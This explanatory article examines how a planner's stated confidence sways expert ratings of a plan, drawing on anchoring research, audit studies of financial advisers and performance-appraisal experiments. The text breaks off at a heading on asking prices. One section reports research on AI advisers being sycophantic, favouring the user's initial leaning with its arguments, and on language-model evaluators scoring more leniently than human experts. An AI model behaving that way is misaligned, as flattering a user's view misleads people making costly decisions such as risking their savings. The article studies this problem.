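# How a planner's stated confidence and views sway expert ratings of a plan, and how to blind raters to them

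## What plan ratings are for, and how the planner's own view gets into them

An expert rating of a plan is a score that someone with relevant experience gives to a proposed course of action before anyone knows how it will turn out. Business-plan competition judges, investors and grant panels all give such ratings. Researchers also collect them to check other judgements against. In *BizSage* (2026), for example, a language model grades the feasibility of business ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers check how well such grades agree with people's. A planner usually tells the experts what she thinks of her plan, and they may then score her confidence along with the plan. A blinded rating avoids this because it comes from someone who has not seen the planner's opinion.

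A planner intends to leave her job and put €60,000 of savings into a bakery. She describes the plan and adds that she is certain it will work. A panel scores the plan's soundness from 1 to 10, where soundness means how likely the plan is to reach her goal at acceptable risk, given the facts available on the day of the rating. The rent and the price of an oven are facts about the plan, but her certainty is a stated view, meaning a remark about the plan's merit. She could have expressed doubt, or no view at all, about the same plan.

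The raters on the panel have no client relationship with the planner and owe her only a fair reading. An adviser answers her directly, and may be a bank employee, a consultant or an AI system. Advisers have a commercial reason to tell her what she already believes. Researchers have studied this incentive through audit studies, in which they send trained "clients" to financial advisers. Raters mostly lack that incentive, so their scores can serve as a check on what advisers tell her.

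### Why a panel stands in for the outcome

It takes years to find out whether the bakery survives, and the planner needs advice before she resigns. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, cited earlier counts of American firms in which 34 to 50% had closed or changed hands after two years and 50 to 71% after five. Whether she opens the bakery or keeps her job, nobody will see how the other choice would have turned out. A single result is also weak evidence about a plan, because roadworks can ruin a sound bakery and a reckless one can get lucky.

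So a panel's score stands in for the truth about a plan, and by some measures it is a poor substitute. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, found that judges' scores in a Nigerian business plan competition had no correlation with survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. To avoid waiting years for outcomes, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper, used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They asked 346 managers and three MBA-trained investors which projects would raise the most. The rank correlation between these forecasts and the actual results (1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for none) was between 0.04 and 0.45.

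There are two ways to read such numbers. Perhaps the experts judge badly, or perhaps the future of a small firm just isn't in its business plan. The Nigerian result leans towards the latter, since McKenzie and Sansone's machine-learning methods did no noticeably better than simpler approaches. The Kickstarter result leans the other way: the best language model reached 0.74 from the same information, so the human forecasters had left something unused. (Money raised in a crowdfunding campaign is of course a narrower thing than the soundness of leaving a job.)

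Neither result makes expert ratings useless for checking advice, because soundness is a judgement on the facts available now, and a fair judgement can precede a bad outcome. But experts mostly don't know the right answer, so we can't count on that knowledge to help them see through a planner's confidence. Csaszar and colleagues make a related point about an earlier study, in which language models' evaluations of startup pitches correlated at 52% with those of venture capitalists. Without outcomes to compare against, high agreement might reflect biases that both sides share. A planner's certainty could easily create such a bias if both the panel and the adviser have read it.

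### Three routes from certainty to a higher score

Suppose the panel scores the bakery higher when the planner writes that she is certain than when she writes that she has doubts. Her stated confidence could have influenced the raters' thinking in at least three ways.

They may have treated her certainty as evidence. She knows the street and her own baking, and perhaps she is certain because of something she forgot to put in the plan. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested the confidence heuristic, the idea that knowing the answer makes people sound sure and that listeners find people who sound sure more convincing. Relying on confidence is reasonable in much of life, but it looks much less reasonable for new businesses. Cooper and colleagues asked 2,994 people who had recently become business owners for their odds of success. A third answered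 10 out of 10, and the mean was 8.1, although the same owners gave businesses like theirs only 5.9. Poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones, and nine characteristics, including education, previous ownership and starting capital, together accounted for about 1% of the variation in their stated odds.

That survey did not track which firms survived, so it shows that optimism had little to do with preparation but not whether it had anything to do with success. Its owners had also already committed themselves, while the baker still has her job, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that people talk up an option once they have chosen it. Even so, a rater who adds a point for the baker's certainty is adding it for something that one in three new owners would have written.

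Anchoring, by contrast, shifts a judgement towards a value or verdict the judge has already seen, by more than the information in it warrants. *What have I just done?* describes the textbook case, in which people give a higher estimate of the Mississippi's length after being asked whether it is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles than after being asked the same question about 70 miles. For the bakery, the anchor is the verdict "it will work" rather than a number. It can sway even a rater who doesn't believe the planner knows anything special, because reading it may make reasons for success easier to think of than reasons for failure.

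A rater may also want to please the planner or spare her feelings. Suppose the rater privately thinks the plan deserves a 4 but writes down a 6 because she plainly hopes for a good score. Her certainty has changed the reported score but not the rater's judgement. When an adviser does this to keep a client or make a sale, it is called catering. A rater has less to gain, but might still raise a score that the planner is going to read.

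One rater can do all of these at once, and you can't tell which from the score alone. A study could separate them by having raters score the confident and doubtful versions under different instructions and measuring how the gap between the two versions' scores changes. The table gives the gap that each explanation predicts.

| What the raters learn before scoring | Certainty as evidence | Anchoring | Pleasing or sparing |
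|---|---|---|---|
| Planners who are certain succeed no more often than planners who doubt | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| A coin toss decided which remark appears on the plan | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap closes |
| The planner will never see any score | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes |

Research on witnesses gives the prediction about track records some support. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Participants stopped relying on confidence alone once they had evidence of a witness's calibration (whether her confidence matched her accuracy). If raters of plans behave the same way, telling them how little a planner's certainty predicts should remove the part of the gap that comes from treating certainty as evidence.

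The coin toss is the clearest test for anchoring, because a random remark contains no information and expresses nobody's hopes. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) reports a similar test, in which experienced legal professionals moved their sentencing decisions towards a demand they knew was random, even when they had thrown the dice themselves. Expertise did not reduce the effect. Incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high demand.

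Other evidence makes it unwise to rely on that result alone. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect (a standardised difference of 0.825 between conditions) but reduced or absent effects for random numbers. In the experiment in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, a transparently random price for a bottle of wine did not anchor people's valuations in a large sample. So if the gap persists under the coin toss, anchoring is the likely cause, but if it closes, anchoring on a sincere remark is still possible. People may discount a remark they know to be random and still be swayed by one they believe is real.

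Keeping scores secret from the planner should make raters less inclined to score a plan so as to please or spare the planner, since a score the planner never sees can do neither. So far this is only a prediction, and it depends on raters believing the promise that the planner won't see their scores.

### A model with one number for the influence

For many purposes it is enough to know how large the total influence is, whatever its source. A simple model does this:

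R = q + βs + e

R is the score a rater gives, and q is the plan's soundness on the same scale. The planner's stated view, s, is −1 if she expresses doubt, 0 if she is silent and +1 if she expresses confidence. The influence coefficient β is how many points the score changes when the planner goes from silent to confident and the plan stays the same. The noise e, which averages zero, covers everything else that makes scores differ, such as a rater's strictness or bad mood.

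With invented figures, let the bakery's soundness be 5 and let β be 0.6. On average the silent version scores 5.0, the confident version 5.6 and the doubtful version 4.4. The confident and doubtful versions differ by

(q + β) − (q − β) = 2β,

which is 1.2 points here. Soundness drops out of the subtraction, and this is what makes the model useful: one can measure the influence without knowing how good the plan really is. Someone who compares the two versions only has to remember to halve the difference.

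Expert ratings of this kind can be very noisy. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,109 expert scores on 307 product ideas. Agreement on exact scores was often close to zero, and sometimes worse than chance. The experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the better half, so part of the disagreement came from some experts marking more strictly than others.

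Adding raters reduces noise but does not reduce β. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 16 independent raters has a standard error of 0.5, and the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.2. But if all 100 have read that the baker is certain, their average still settles at 5.6 instead of 5.0, so a larger panel only estimates the biased score more precisely.

The model is crude. It makes confidence add exactly as much as doubt subtracts, though there is no particular reason this should hold. It must also break down near the ends of the scale, since a plan that already scores 10 cannot score higher. And it uses a single β for all raters, who may well differ even in its sign. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident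 ones. Such a rater might mark the baker down for being certain. An average β near zero could thus mean that her remark influenced nobody, or that it raised some scores and lowered others.

### The anchoring index

Planners also state numbers: a sales forecast, an asking price, a score for their own plan. For these there is an older measure, the anchoring index, which goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. Two groups see different anchors and then estimate the same quantity. The index is the difference between the groups' estimates (usually their medians) divided by the difference between the anchors they saw:

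anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group of raters reads that the baker expects first-year sales of €180,000 and another reads €120,000. If their median estimates are €160,000 and €130,000, the index is 30,000 / 60,000, or 0.5. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and 1 means the estimates move as far apart as the anchors. The anchors should be far apart but believable, so Jacowitz and Kahneman first asked a separate group for estimates without any anchor and used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those.

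An index above zero does not by itself prove an error. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) reports a mean index of 0.61 from an experiment in a mobile game whose players predict things like flight times and share prices. Most of the anchors were true figures, such as the longest or shortest recent flight time, and a sensible player would give those some weight. In a further 12 questions, the anchor was an invented forecast attributed to a named member of the game's team, and these forecasts moved players' answers more than the true figures did. The players may have anchored harder on a person's forecast, or they may have assumed that she knew something. Either would raise the index, so telling them apart takes the same kind of extra test as the baker's certainty.

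### Why this matters for judging AI advisers

The baker may well put her plan to an AI system, which could be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or praise the user more than the facts support. Detecting this requires a measure of what the facts support. Counting friendly arguments is not enough. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's initial leaning, yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Some of their tasks had a correct answer to check the advice against, but the bakery plan has none. Users' own opinions aren't a reliable measure either. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) rated an AI system's advice above human advice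 for quality (3.72 against 2.63) while also perceiving more sycophancy in it (5.68 against 4.81). The remaining option is to ask experts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had 26 payment-industry experts score written assessments of merchant risk on the same ten-point rubric that language models had used, and the models' scores were 0.46 points higher on average. Calling the models lenient means trusting the experts' scores. Nobody could trust the scores of a bakery panel that had read how certain the baker was, because her certainty would raise them and so hide part of an adviser's sycophancy.

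## What audit studies of financial advice found

In an audit study, researchers hire people, called auditors, to pose as clients and book ordinary appointments with professionals. The auditors follow a script that keeps most details the same, such as the sum to invest and the reason for investing it. The researchers vary one trait and randomly assign its versions to advisers. With enough visits, differences between advisers average out, so the researchers can attribute any remaining gap in the advice to that trait.

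Researchers have long used such audits to study discrimination, by varying the client's race or sex. Three studies of financial advice varied something closer to a stated view: a portfolio the client already favoured, a belief about which insurance was right, or confidence in making decisions alone.

A known weakness of audit studies is that two auditors reciting the same script can still differ in dress, charm or apparent income, and an adviser may react to those differences. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, gave each auditor different scripts on different days so that they could compare visits by the same person. They also told neither the auditors nor their manager what the study was about, and they paid an insurance salesman to receive some of the auditors unannounced and report whether they kept to the script. Bhattacharya,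 Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, instead had each auditor play one character throughout, to avoid slips. Their comparison of confident with unconfident clients is therefore also a comparison of two groups of about 16 people each. They allowed for this in their margins of error, but their hundreds of visits still provide less independent information than the same number of visits by different auditors would.

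A panel of experts has to judge whether advice on the bakery plan is bad. The finance researchers avoided needing a panel by choosing cases in which one option is better than another for nearly any client, whatever her preferences. Because their standard of good advice does not depend on experts who have heard the client talk, the studies are unusually clean evidence on whether advisers adjust their advice to suit a client's views.

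### Boston: agreement where it paid

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) studied whether advisers correct their clients' mistakes or reinforce them. Schoar (2025) describes the four kinds of client they sent to advisers in her lecture slides, *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*. One held 30% of the money in sectors with high past returns and asked about putting a large share of it there (return-chasing). Another held 30% in shares of the company she said she worked for and asked about buying more. A third held index funds, which follow a whole market at low cost, and asked about them. The last held cash and certificates of deposit and asked for general advice.

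Clients proposed three strategies: chasing returns, holding company stock, and holding an index portfolio. The index portfolio was the sound one, but it went against the adviser's interests because index funds carry low fees. Return-chasing was the only strategy of the three that served those interests.

Advisers resisted clients with index funds the most, even though theirs was the right choice among the three strategies, so advisers were not simply agreeing with each client. Compared with return-chasers, clients with index funds were 28.4 percentage points less likely to be told to invest more in their existing strategy, and clients with company stock were 16.5 points less likely. Advisers were also 39.7 points more likely to argue against the existing strategy when it was the index portfolio.

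The advisers suggested changing the client's current strategy in 67% of visits and encouraged more of it in only 13%. They recommended actively managed funds in half of all visits and index funds in a tenth. Still, 70% of the auditors said they would go back to the same adviser with their own money.

Secondary accounts disagree about the size of this study, mainly because it grew. The 2012 paper covers the Boston area, while the later version that Schoar presents covers 456 visits in Boston and New York. The shares in the previous paragraph come from all 456 visits. The comparisons between portfolios, including the differences of 28.4 and 39.7 points, come from a regression on 204 visits.

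These results may partly reflect the advisers' incentive to sell. Besides brokers, the sample included fiduciary advisers, who have a duty to put the client's interests first. Schoar reports that the effects were stronger for brokers, so the size of the effect depended on how the adviser earned a living. Her comparison also suggests some effect among fiduciaries, but she gives no figure for either group, and the effect among fiduciaries could have been almost zero.

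A more serious problem with using the Boston study as evidence about stated views is that the clients differed in what they owned as well as in what they seemed to want. The plan therefore changed along with the opinion, so both q and s in the rating model changed. The study shows which plans advisers endorse, and that they will contradict a client when they earn more by doing so. It can't isolate the effect of an opinion, which would require changing the opinion while keeping the facts the same.

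### India: following a belief that was wrong

Anagol and colleagues sent auditors to life insurance agents in two large Indian cities. Term insurance pays out only if the client dies within a set period. Whole life insurance, including endowment policies, combines cover with savings, costs far more and earns the agent much more commission.

Whole life insurance was also a bad buy for most people in India. In one of the study's examples, a man of 35 pays 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years for an endowment policy with 500,000 rupees of basic cover. A term policy with the same basic cover costs 2,767 rupees a year. If he buys the term policy instead and puts the difference into government savings certificates at 8%, his family has at least as much protection in every year, and after 25 years his savings alone are worth 50% more than the endowment policy. Whole life might still suit someone who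 cannot save unless forced to, and the study used this in its design.

In one audit study, researchers varied the client's need and the client's belief independently. In half the visits, the auditor signalled a need for term insurance by asking for affordable cover in case he died early. In the other half, he signalled a need for whole life insurance by admitting that he lacked the discipline to save. He also mentioned having heard that one of the two products might be good for him, which matched his need in some visits and contradicted it in others.

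When a client expressed a belief in term insurance, the chance that the agent's recommendation included a term policy rose by 10 percentage points. Actually needing term insurance raised it by 12 points. The stated belief had about the same effect whether or not it matched the client's need.

Agents moved towards the client's stated view even when agreeing cost them money. When a client needed whole life insurance but had heard good things about term, correcting him would have served him and earned the agent a larger commission. Agents still moved towards term. *Understanding the Incentives of Commissions Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that contradicting a client, even one who is wrong, may be a poor way to close a sale. An agent earns more from a smaller commission than from losing the sale.

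A client's preference for the right product changed the advice only slightly, and the agent's commission determined most of it. When a client both needed term insurance and favoured it, more than 60% of visits still ended with a recommendation of whole life. Agents mostly responded to the client's preference by adding a term policy to the whole life one, and the share who recommended term alone rose by only 2 points. Among all clients who needed term, 5% were advised to buy term alone and 74% to buy whole life alone.

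Some of these agents may have believed their own advice. The official study guide for Indian insurance agents described whole life insurance as a product that nothing else could replicate. Such ignorance could explain why the advice was so bad on average, but not why agents changed it after a passing remark from the client.

Anagol and colleagues considered whether the agents took the remark as information, since a client who has heard that term insurance is good might be the sort of client who needs it. They found this explanation unconvincing. An agent who used the belief only to guess at the need should have given it less weight when the client had just stated a contrary need, and the study found no sign of that. The argument is reasonable, but the study could have missed a modest difference.

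The test of competition is better evidence that the agents were thinking about the sale. In half the visits the auditor said his belief about which insurance to buy came from a friend, and in the other half from a rival agent he was thinking of buying from. When the auditor needed term insurance but said he believed in whole life, agents were 10 percentage points more likely to recommend term if the mistaken idea came from the rival, since disagreeing could then win them the customer.

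#### What disclosure changed

On 1 July 2010, India's insurance regulator began to require agents to disclose their commission on one product, the unit-linked policy, which resembles whole life insurance but invests the savings in shares. The change roughly tested whether advice improves when agents must reveal what they earn from it. Agents already had to disclose the total charges, so clients learned little from the new rule about the cost but a good deal about the agent's motive.

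Anagol and colleagues compared 149 visits before the rule with 108 after it. In each visit, the auditor began by asking about unit-linked policies. Recommendations of these policies fell by 25 percentage points, or by 19 after adjusting for insurer type, auditor and meeting place. Instead of term insurance, agents switched to ordinary whole life, which paid a high commission that they still did not have to disclose. Whether the auditor asked about commission made no detectable difference.

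This is a before-and-after comparison, and more of the later visits went to the state-owned insurer. But that change in the mix of agents is unlikely to explain the fall, which was abrupt and also appeared among agents of state-owned insurers alone. The rule covered only one product. A rule covering every policy might have worked quite differently, because agents would have had no exempt product to recommend instead.

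### Hong Kong: clients who sounded confident

Of the three studies, only the one in Hong Kong varied confidence itself. In 2018 and 2019, Bhattacharya and colleagues sent auditors to 102 branches of 65 local firms, which yielded 463 usable visits. Every auditor gave the same investment goal, amount and time horizon, and asked for specific products to buy for retirement. Each played one of eight characters, who combined high or low confidence, high or low risk tolerance, and a plan to retire in Hong Kong or possibly abroad.

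A confident auditor told the adviser, "I usually make financial decisions myself", and added that he had come only because a good friend insisted. An unconfident auditor said he needed advice because a spouse or parents had always made the important decisions.

The researchers counted advice as undiversified if the adviser recommended only individual risky securities, such as shares in two or three companies, and as home-biased if everything recommended was local. About 38% of visits produced undiversified advice and 39% home-biased advice. Both kinds of advice expose the client to risks that a broader portfolio would remove without lowering the expected return. Even a client who enjoys risk does better with a risky but diversified portfolio.

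Clients' confidence made the advice worse. Across all visits, confident clients were 11.7 percentage points more likely than unconfident ones to receive undiversified advice, after adjusting for the auditors' age, education, wealth and trading experience (11.0 without adjustment). Because no auditor was neutral, this gap corresponds to 2β in the rating model, which would put β at about 6 points.

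Of the visits, 388 were to securities firms, which trade on the stock exchange themselves and keep the whole commission on each trade. The other 75 were to financial planning firms, which have to pass trades to a broker and share the commission, but sell a wider range of products and charge higher fees for more personal service. The table shows the change in the chance of each kind of bad advice, in percentage points, with the same adjustments. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

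| Client's trait | Undiversified, securities firms | Undiversified, planning firms | Home-biased, securities firms | Home-biased, planning firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | +12.0* | +20.6* | +6.9 | +26.1* |
| High risk tolerance | −4.3 | +12.5 | −23.4* | −16.1 |
| Plans to retire in Hong Kong | −6.3 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +8.3 |

Confidence was the only trait for which every estimate pointed towards worse advice. The results for the other traits fit poorly with the idea of catering, because advisers did not match each recommendation to each preference. Clients who said they were born in Hong Kong and would retire there should have been the easiest to sell local shares to, but advisers were hardly more likely to offer them only local shares. Advisers were not significantly more likely to recommend only individual shares to clients with an appetite for risk, and those at securities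 firms were much less likely to give these clients purely local advice.

Bhattacharya and colleagues' main conclusions held when they treated "no advice" as a separate outcome. In 30% of visits the adviser recommended no specific product, and the researchers had otherwise counted these visits as free of bad advice. Under that count, confident clients would look worse advised even if they were merely more likely to get a recommendation.

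The script poses a harder problem because it combines confidence with a habit of deciding alone and some reluctance to see an adviser. An adviser might reasonably conclude that this client picks his own shares and would like a few suggestions. The authors point out that if advisers had taken the script as a sign of real financial knowledge, confident clients should have received better advice. But an adviser could also take the client for an amateur and still give him the kind of share tips he seems to want.

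#### Women at planning firms

The paper's main finding is that planning firms gave undiversified advice to 36.8% of female auditors but only 13.5% of male auditors. At securities firms, the figures were 42.6% for women and 39.3% for men, too close to distinguish. Avoiding securities firms, which gave worse advice overall, therefore helped men a lot but women only a little.

At the planning firms, confidence seemed to hurt female clients more than male clients. The adjusted chance of getting undiversified advice rose from 25.7% for unconfident women to 53.7% for confident women, and from 8.0% to 18.6% for men. The authors conclude that planners respond more strongly to a client's traits when the client is a woman.

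That conclusion needs some caution, because all four percentages come from 75 visits. The rise was 28.0 points for women and 10.6 for men, a difference of 17.4. If the two rises are treated as independent, their reported standard errors give a standard error of about 18 points for that difference. The data are therefore consistent with a much stronger response to confident women, but also with no difference at all. There is firmer evidence that planning firms advised women worse on average and that confidence worsened advice across the whole sample.

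### How commission produces catering

Bhattacharya and colleagues explain their results with a model of an adviser who weighs income now against the chance of keeping the client. In slightly simplified notation, the adviser's payoff is

Π = [f + m(γ)] × θ − C(γ)

where γ measures how bad the advice is, with zero for the best advice. The fee f does not depend on the advice, but the commission m(γ) grows as the advice gets worse, because buying several separate shares generates more trades than buying one fund. θ is the probability that the client stays, and C(γ) is the cost of advising badly, such as a penalty or a bad conscience. This cost rises faster and faster as γ grows. The adviser makes the advice worse until the extra expected commission just equals the extra cost:

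m′(γ) × θ = C′(γ)

Confidence enters through θ. The paper assumes that confident clients like bold recommendations and are more likely to stay with an adviser who makes them, which raises the left-hand side, so the adviser goes further. Clients who know more about finance are more likely to notice bad advice and leave, which makes catering to them less rewarding. If planners believe that their female clients know less than their male ones, they will cater to women more. In this account, the male and female clients of securities firms have similar, moderate knowledge, so the firms have no reason to treat them differently. The paper argues that if advisers simply disliked confident women, this should have appeared at both kinds of firm, but there was a clear gap between the sexes at only one.

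An invented example shows how the effect of a client's confidence depends on the adviser's commission. Let γ be the badness of the advice, kγ the commission and γ²/2 the cost, so that the adviser's best choice is γ = kθ. If confidence raises θ from 0.5 to 0.7, γ rises from 1.0 to 1.4 when k = 2, and from 0.25 to 0.35 when k = 0.5. When k = 0, γ stays at zero whatever the client says, because the adviser earns nothing extra from bad advice.

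The Indian results partly support the assumption about θ. In a further experiment there, auditors who claimed some familiarity with insurance products were 10 percentage points more likely to hear a recommendation that included term insurance, as one would expect if agents fear that informed clients will see through them (the estimate was significant only at the 10% level). A laboratory experiment that Schoar describes fits the assumption less well. Participants first stated whether they favoured active or passive investing, then watched a video of an adviser arguing for one or the other. Those with high financial literacy gave low ratings to advisers who argued against passive investing, while those with low literacy rated all the advice much alike. If that holds in real offices, an adviser risks little by contradicting uninformed clients, yet the Hong Kong model predicts that advisers will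 humour these clients most. Advisers may still cater to them because they wrongly believe they have to.

### From advisers to raters

Unlike all these advisers, a member of the bakery panel has nothing to sell and need not meet the baker. With k = 0, the Hong Kong model does not predict that her score will rise with the baker's confidence. The 11.7 points from Hong Kong are therefore not evidence that panels overrate confident planners, because the best available explanation for that figure is an incentive the panel lacks.

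The audits also recorded only what advisers recommended, not what they privately thought. An Indian agent could have known that term insurance was the better buy and still recommended whole life to a client who favoured it. If so, the client's opinion changed the recommendation but not the agent's judgement. A panel is used for its judgement, which can change without any commission if raters treat certainty as evidence or anchor on it. The audits were not designed to detect either effect. If anything, the Boston advisers who argued against index funds show that professionals can resist a client's stated preference when they have a motive to.

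Both groups of clients also made weaker claims than the baker, who says flatly that she is certain her plan will work. The confident clients in Hong Kong described how they usually make decisions and gave no opinion on any particular investment. The Indian clients repeated something they had heard and hedged it with "may". The baker's remark might sway a rater more because it is a stronger claim about the plan being rated, or less because raters expect founders to talk like that. A change in how often an adviser recommends a product also can't be converted into points on a scale from 1 to 10.

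The studies do show that licensed professionals gave different answers to clients in the same circumstances, depending on what the client said about herself or the product. So when an adviser has heard the planner's view and could profit from her business, the advice cannot serve as a rating of her plan. This applies to panels more often than one might think. An accountant who scores the bakery's plan and hopes to do its books next year has a financial interest like that of the advisers studied, whatever his role on the panel. Organisers can screen out such people and keep planners and raters apart.

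Experiments on appraisers and managers can test whether a stated view still sways evaluators who have nothing to sell. These experiments can use the logic of an audit study without its weakest part, the actors, because a written plan needs nobody to present it. This prevents differences in the actors' clothes from being mistaken for an effect of confidence.

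## What happens when evaluators see a self-rating or an asking price first

Many firms ask employees to rate their own work each year and show the result to the manager before she gives her own rating. Similarly, a valuer often knows the seller's asking price before she looks round a house. Both evaluators first learn the opinion of someone with a stake in the outcome, as a panel does when it reads that the baker is certain. In experiments on both situations, the participants earned no commission for agreeing.

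### Self-ratings in the laboratory

In the basic experiment, participants rate a piece of a subordinate's office work after reading the subordinate's self-rating. All participants see the same work, but the researchers make up the self-rating, showing a high one to some participants and a low one to others.

In an early experiment by Klimoski and Inks, *Accountability forces in performance appraisal* (1990), participants gave higher ratings after seeing a high self-rating, and lower ratings after a low one, than when they saw no self-rating. This summary comes from *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted?* by Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal, which also cites a 1998 experiment by Shore, Adams and Tashchian. In that experiment, 203 subjects rated clerical work significantly higher after a favourable self-assessment than after an unfavourable one. *Effects of Sex on Raters'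 Accountability* (2003) reports the same pattern among 130 undergraduates, whatever the sex of the rater or the person rated.

Two later experiments suggest that the effect depends on how good the work is. In *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), 261 undergraduates rated a subordinate's clerical work, which was either very good or moderately poor. Her self-rating changed their scores for poor work but not for good work. The researchers concluded that the raters were influenced more by wanting to please her than by coming to agree with her.

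*Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007) independently varied whether business students saw a self-rating and whether they expected to give feedback on the work they scored. When the work was poor, seeing a self-rating and expecting to give feedback each made scores more lenient, and students who did both gave the highest scores. When the work was good, neither made a significant difference.

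One might think that simple anchoring explains all this, since a high self-rating is further from a rater's own view of poor work than from her view of good work. A little algebra shows that it explains only part of it. Suppose a rater averages her own view, q, with the self-rating, a, and gives the self-rating a weight of λ:

R = (1 − λ)q + λa

With an invented λ of 0.2, the scores on a ten-point scale would be as follows.

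| Rater's own view of the work | Sees a self-rating of 3 | Sees no self-rating | Sees a self-rating of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor work (3) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Good work (8) | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

Compared with seeing no self-rating, seeing a high one adds 1.2 points to poor work and only 0.2 to good work. This fits the 2007 result if the self-ratings in that study were favourable. But the gap between the high and low self-ratings is 1.2 points in both rows, because q again cancels out. Averaging therefore predicts that self-ratings would also have moved scores for good work in the 2002 experiment, but they did not.

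A wish to please fits the 2002 result better, because raters who admire the work have nothing unpleasant to say. Still, the experiment compared *very* good work with only *moderately* poor work. The good work may have been so clearly good that raters didn't need another opinion, or they may have taken a low self-rating of it for modesty. The quality of a business plan is rarely as clear as that of very good typing, so the planner's view may influence raters more, even when the plan is strong.

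In the 2007 study, self-ratings had an effect separate from that of expected feedback, so the result only partly supports the idea that raters would stop being lenient if they never had to face the planner. Keeping them apart might remove only the leniency that comes from expected feedback.

The 2002 experiment also gave some students objective information about how people normally perform on the task, and this affected their scores more than the self-rating did. Clerical work has a clear standard for normal performance. For the bakery plan, raters have at best the survival record of other bakeries, which is much less informative about this plan.

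### A year in which managers could not see self-ratings

None of these students had to deal afterwards with the consequences of their ratings or with the person they rated. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, studied managers at a multinational financial services firm. The figures below come from the working paper that preceded the article. Employees at the firm rate themselves from 1 to 5, and managers normally see these self-ratings before giving their own. In 2016 the firm collected self-ratings as usual but failed to pass them on to managers in time. Employees didn't know this would happen, and their average self-rating was 3.52, the same as in the three other years studied.

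Managers' average score fell from 3.22 in the normal years to 3.19 in 2016. The drop is statistically significant (with about 38,000 ratings from the normal years and 11,700 from 2016) but only about 4% of a standard deviation. The correlation between managers' scores and self-ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.41. In an interview for The Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance*, Bohnet described the scores as "much less correlated", which seems too strong for a fall of that size.

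In 2016, managers' ratings still correlated with employees' self-ratings almost as strongly as before, although the managers had not seen that year's self-ratings. Most of the usual correlation must therefore have come from something other than seeing the self-ratings, such as shared knowledge of how the year had gone. Similarly, a correlation between planners' self-ratings and a panel's scores is very poor evidence that the self-ratings influenced the panel, because planners with better plans may simply be more confident.

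The averaging formula gives two rough estimates of λ, the weight managers put on a self-rating. When managers didn't see self-ratings, they scored employees 0.33 points below the employees' own ratings (3.52 − 3.19). Seeing them closed that gap by 0.03 points, which makes λ about 0.09. The second estimate compares how much managers' scores rose with each extra point of self-rating. They rose about 0.437 points in 2016, when managers didn't see self-ratings, and 0.466 in normal years. If seeing the self-rating explains the difference, then λ × (1 − 0.437) = 0.029, and λ is about 0.05.

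Both estimates could be too low. The firm encouraged managers to give 5% of their staff the top score, 25% a 4, 45% a 3, 20% a 2 and 5% the bottom score. Such quotas keep the average near 3.05 even if self-ratings sway managers. Managers had also met to adjust their ratings before Bohnet and colleagues analysed them, which could have removed some of the self-ratings' influence.

The error could also run in the other direction, because the firm did not choose 2016 at random and something else may have lowered scores that year. The working paper attributes the mishap to a time crunch, while Harvard Kennedy School, where Bohnet teaches, describes a software glitch. If managers were also short of time, rushing could have changed their scores.

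#### Last year's rating as a substitute

In 2016, when managers could not see the self-ratings, their scores correlated more strongly with their own ratings from the previous year (0.43) than in normal years (0.38). Kristal and colleagues conclude that managers anchored on their earlier ratings instead. But they have no record of who looked up an old rating, and managers might have relied more on their memory of each employee. The old self-ratings may also have had some influence on the 2016 scores, because managers had seen them when they gave the earlier ratings.

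New employees had no earlier rating at the firm. If managers relied on old ratings for everyone else when self-ratings were hidden, hiding them should have made more difference for newcomers, and it did. The average score fell by 0.12 points for newly hired men (from 2.84 to 2.71, with the drop calculated before rounding) and by 0.05 for newly hired women. The newcomers of 2016 may have differed from those of other years. But a bakery panel is in much the same position as these managers, since it knows nothing about the baker's past. It also has less information than they did, because they had watched the newcomers work for months.

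Hiding the self-ratings from managers did little to help groups who rated themselves modestly. Women rated themselves 3.44 on average and men 3.58, but the gaps between groups in managers' scores barely changed when managers couldn't see these ratings, partly because managers had already been marking women down less than men relative to their self-ratings. Among newcomers, women of colour, who gave themselves the lowest ratings, did seem to benefit, but the researchers treat this as only suggestive (p = 0.14 in the full test).

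Bohnet told The Harvard Gazette that the firm has since stopped sharing self-ratings with managers, even though her team could not demonstrate the influence as firmly as it would have liked.

### Asking prices and estate agents

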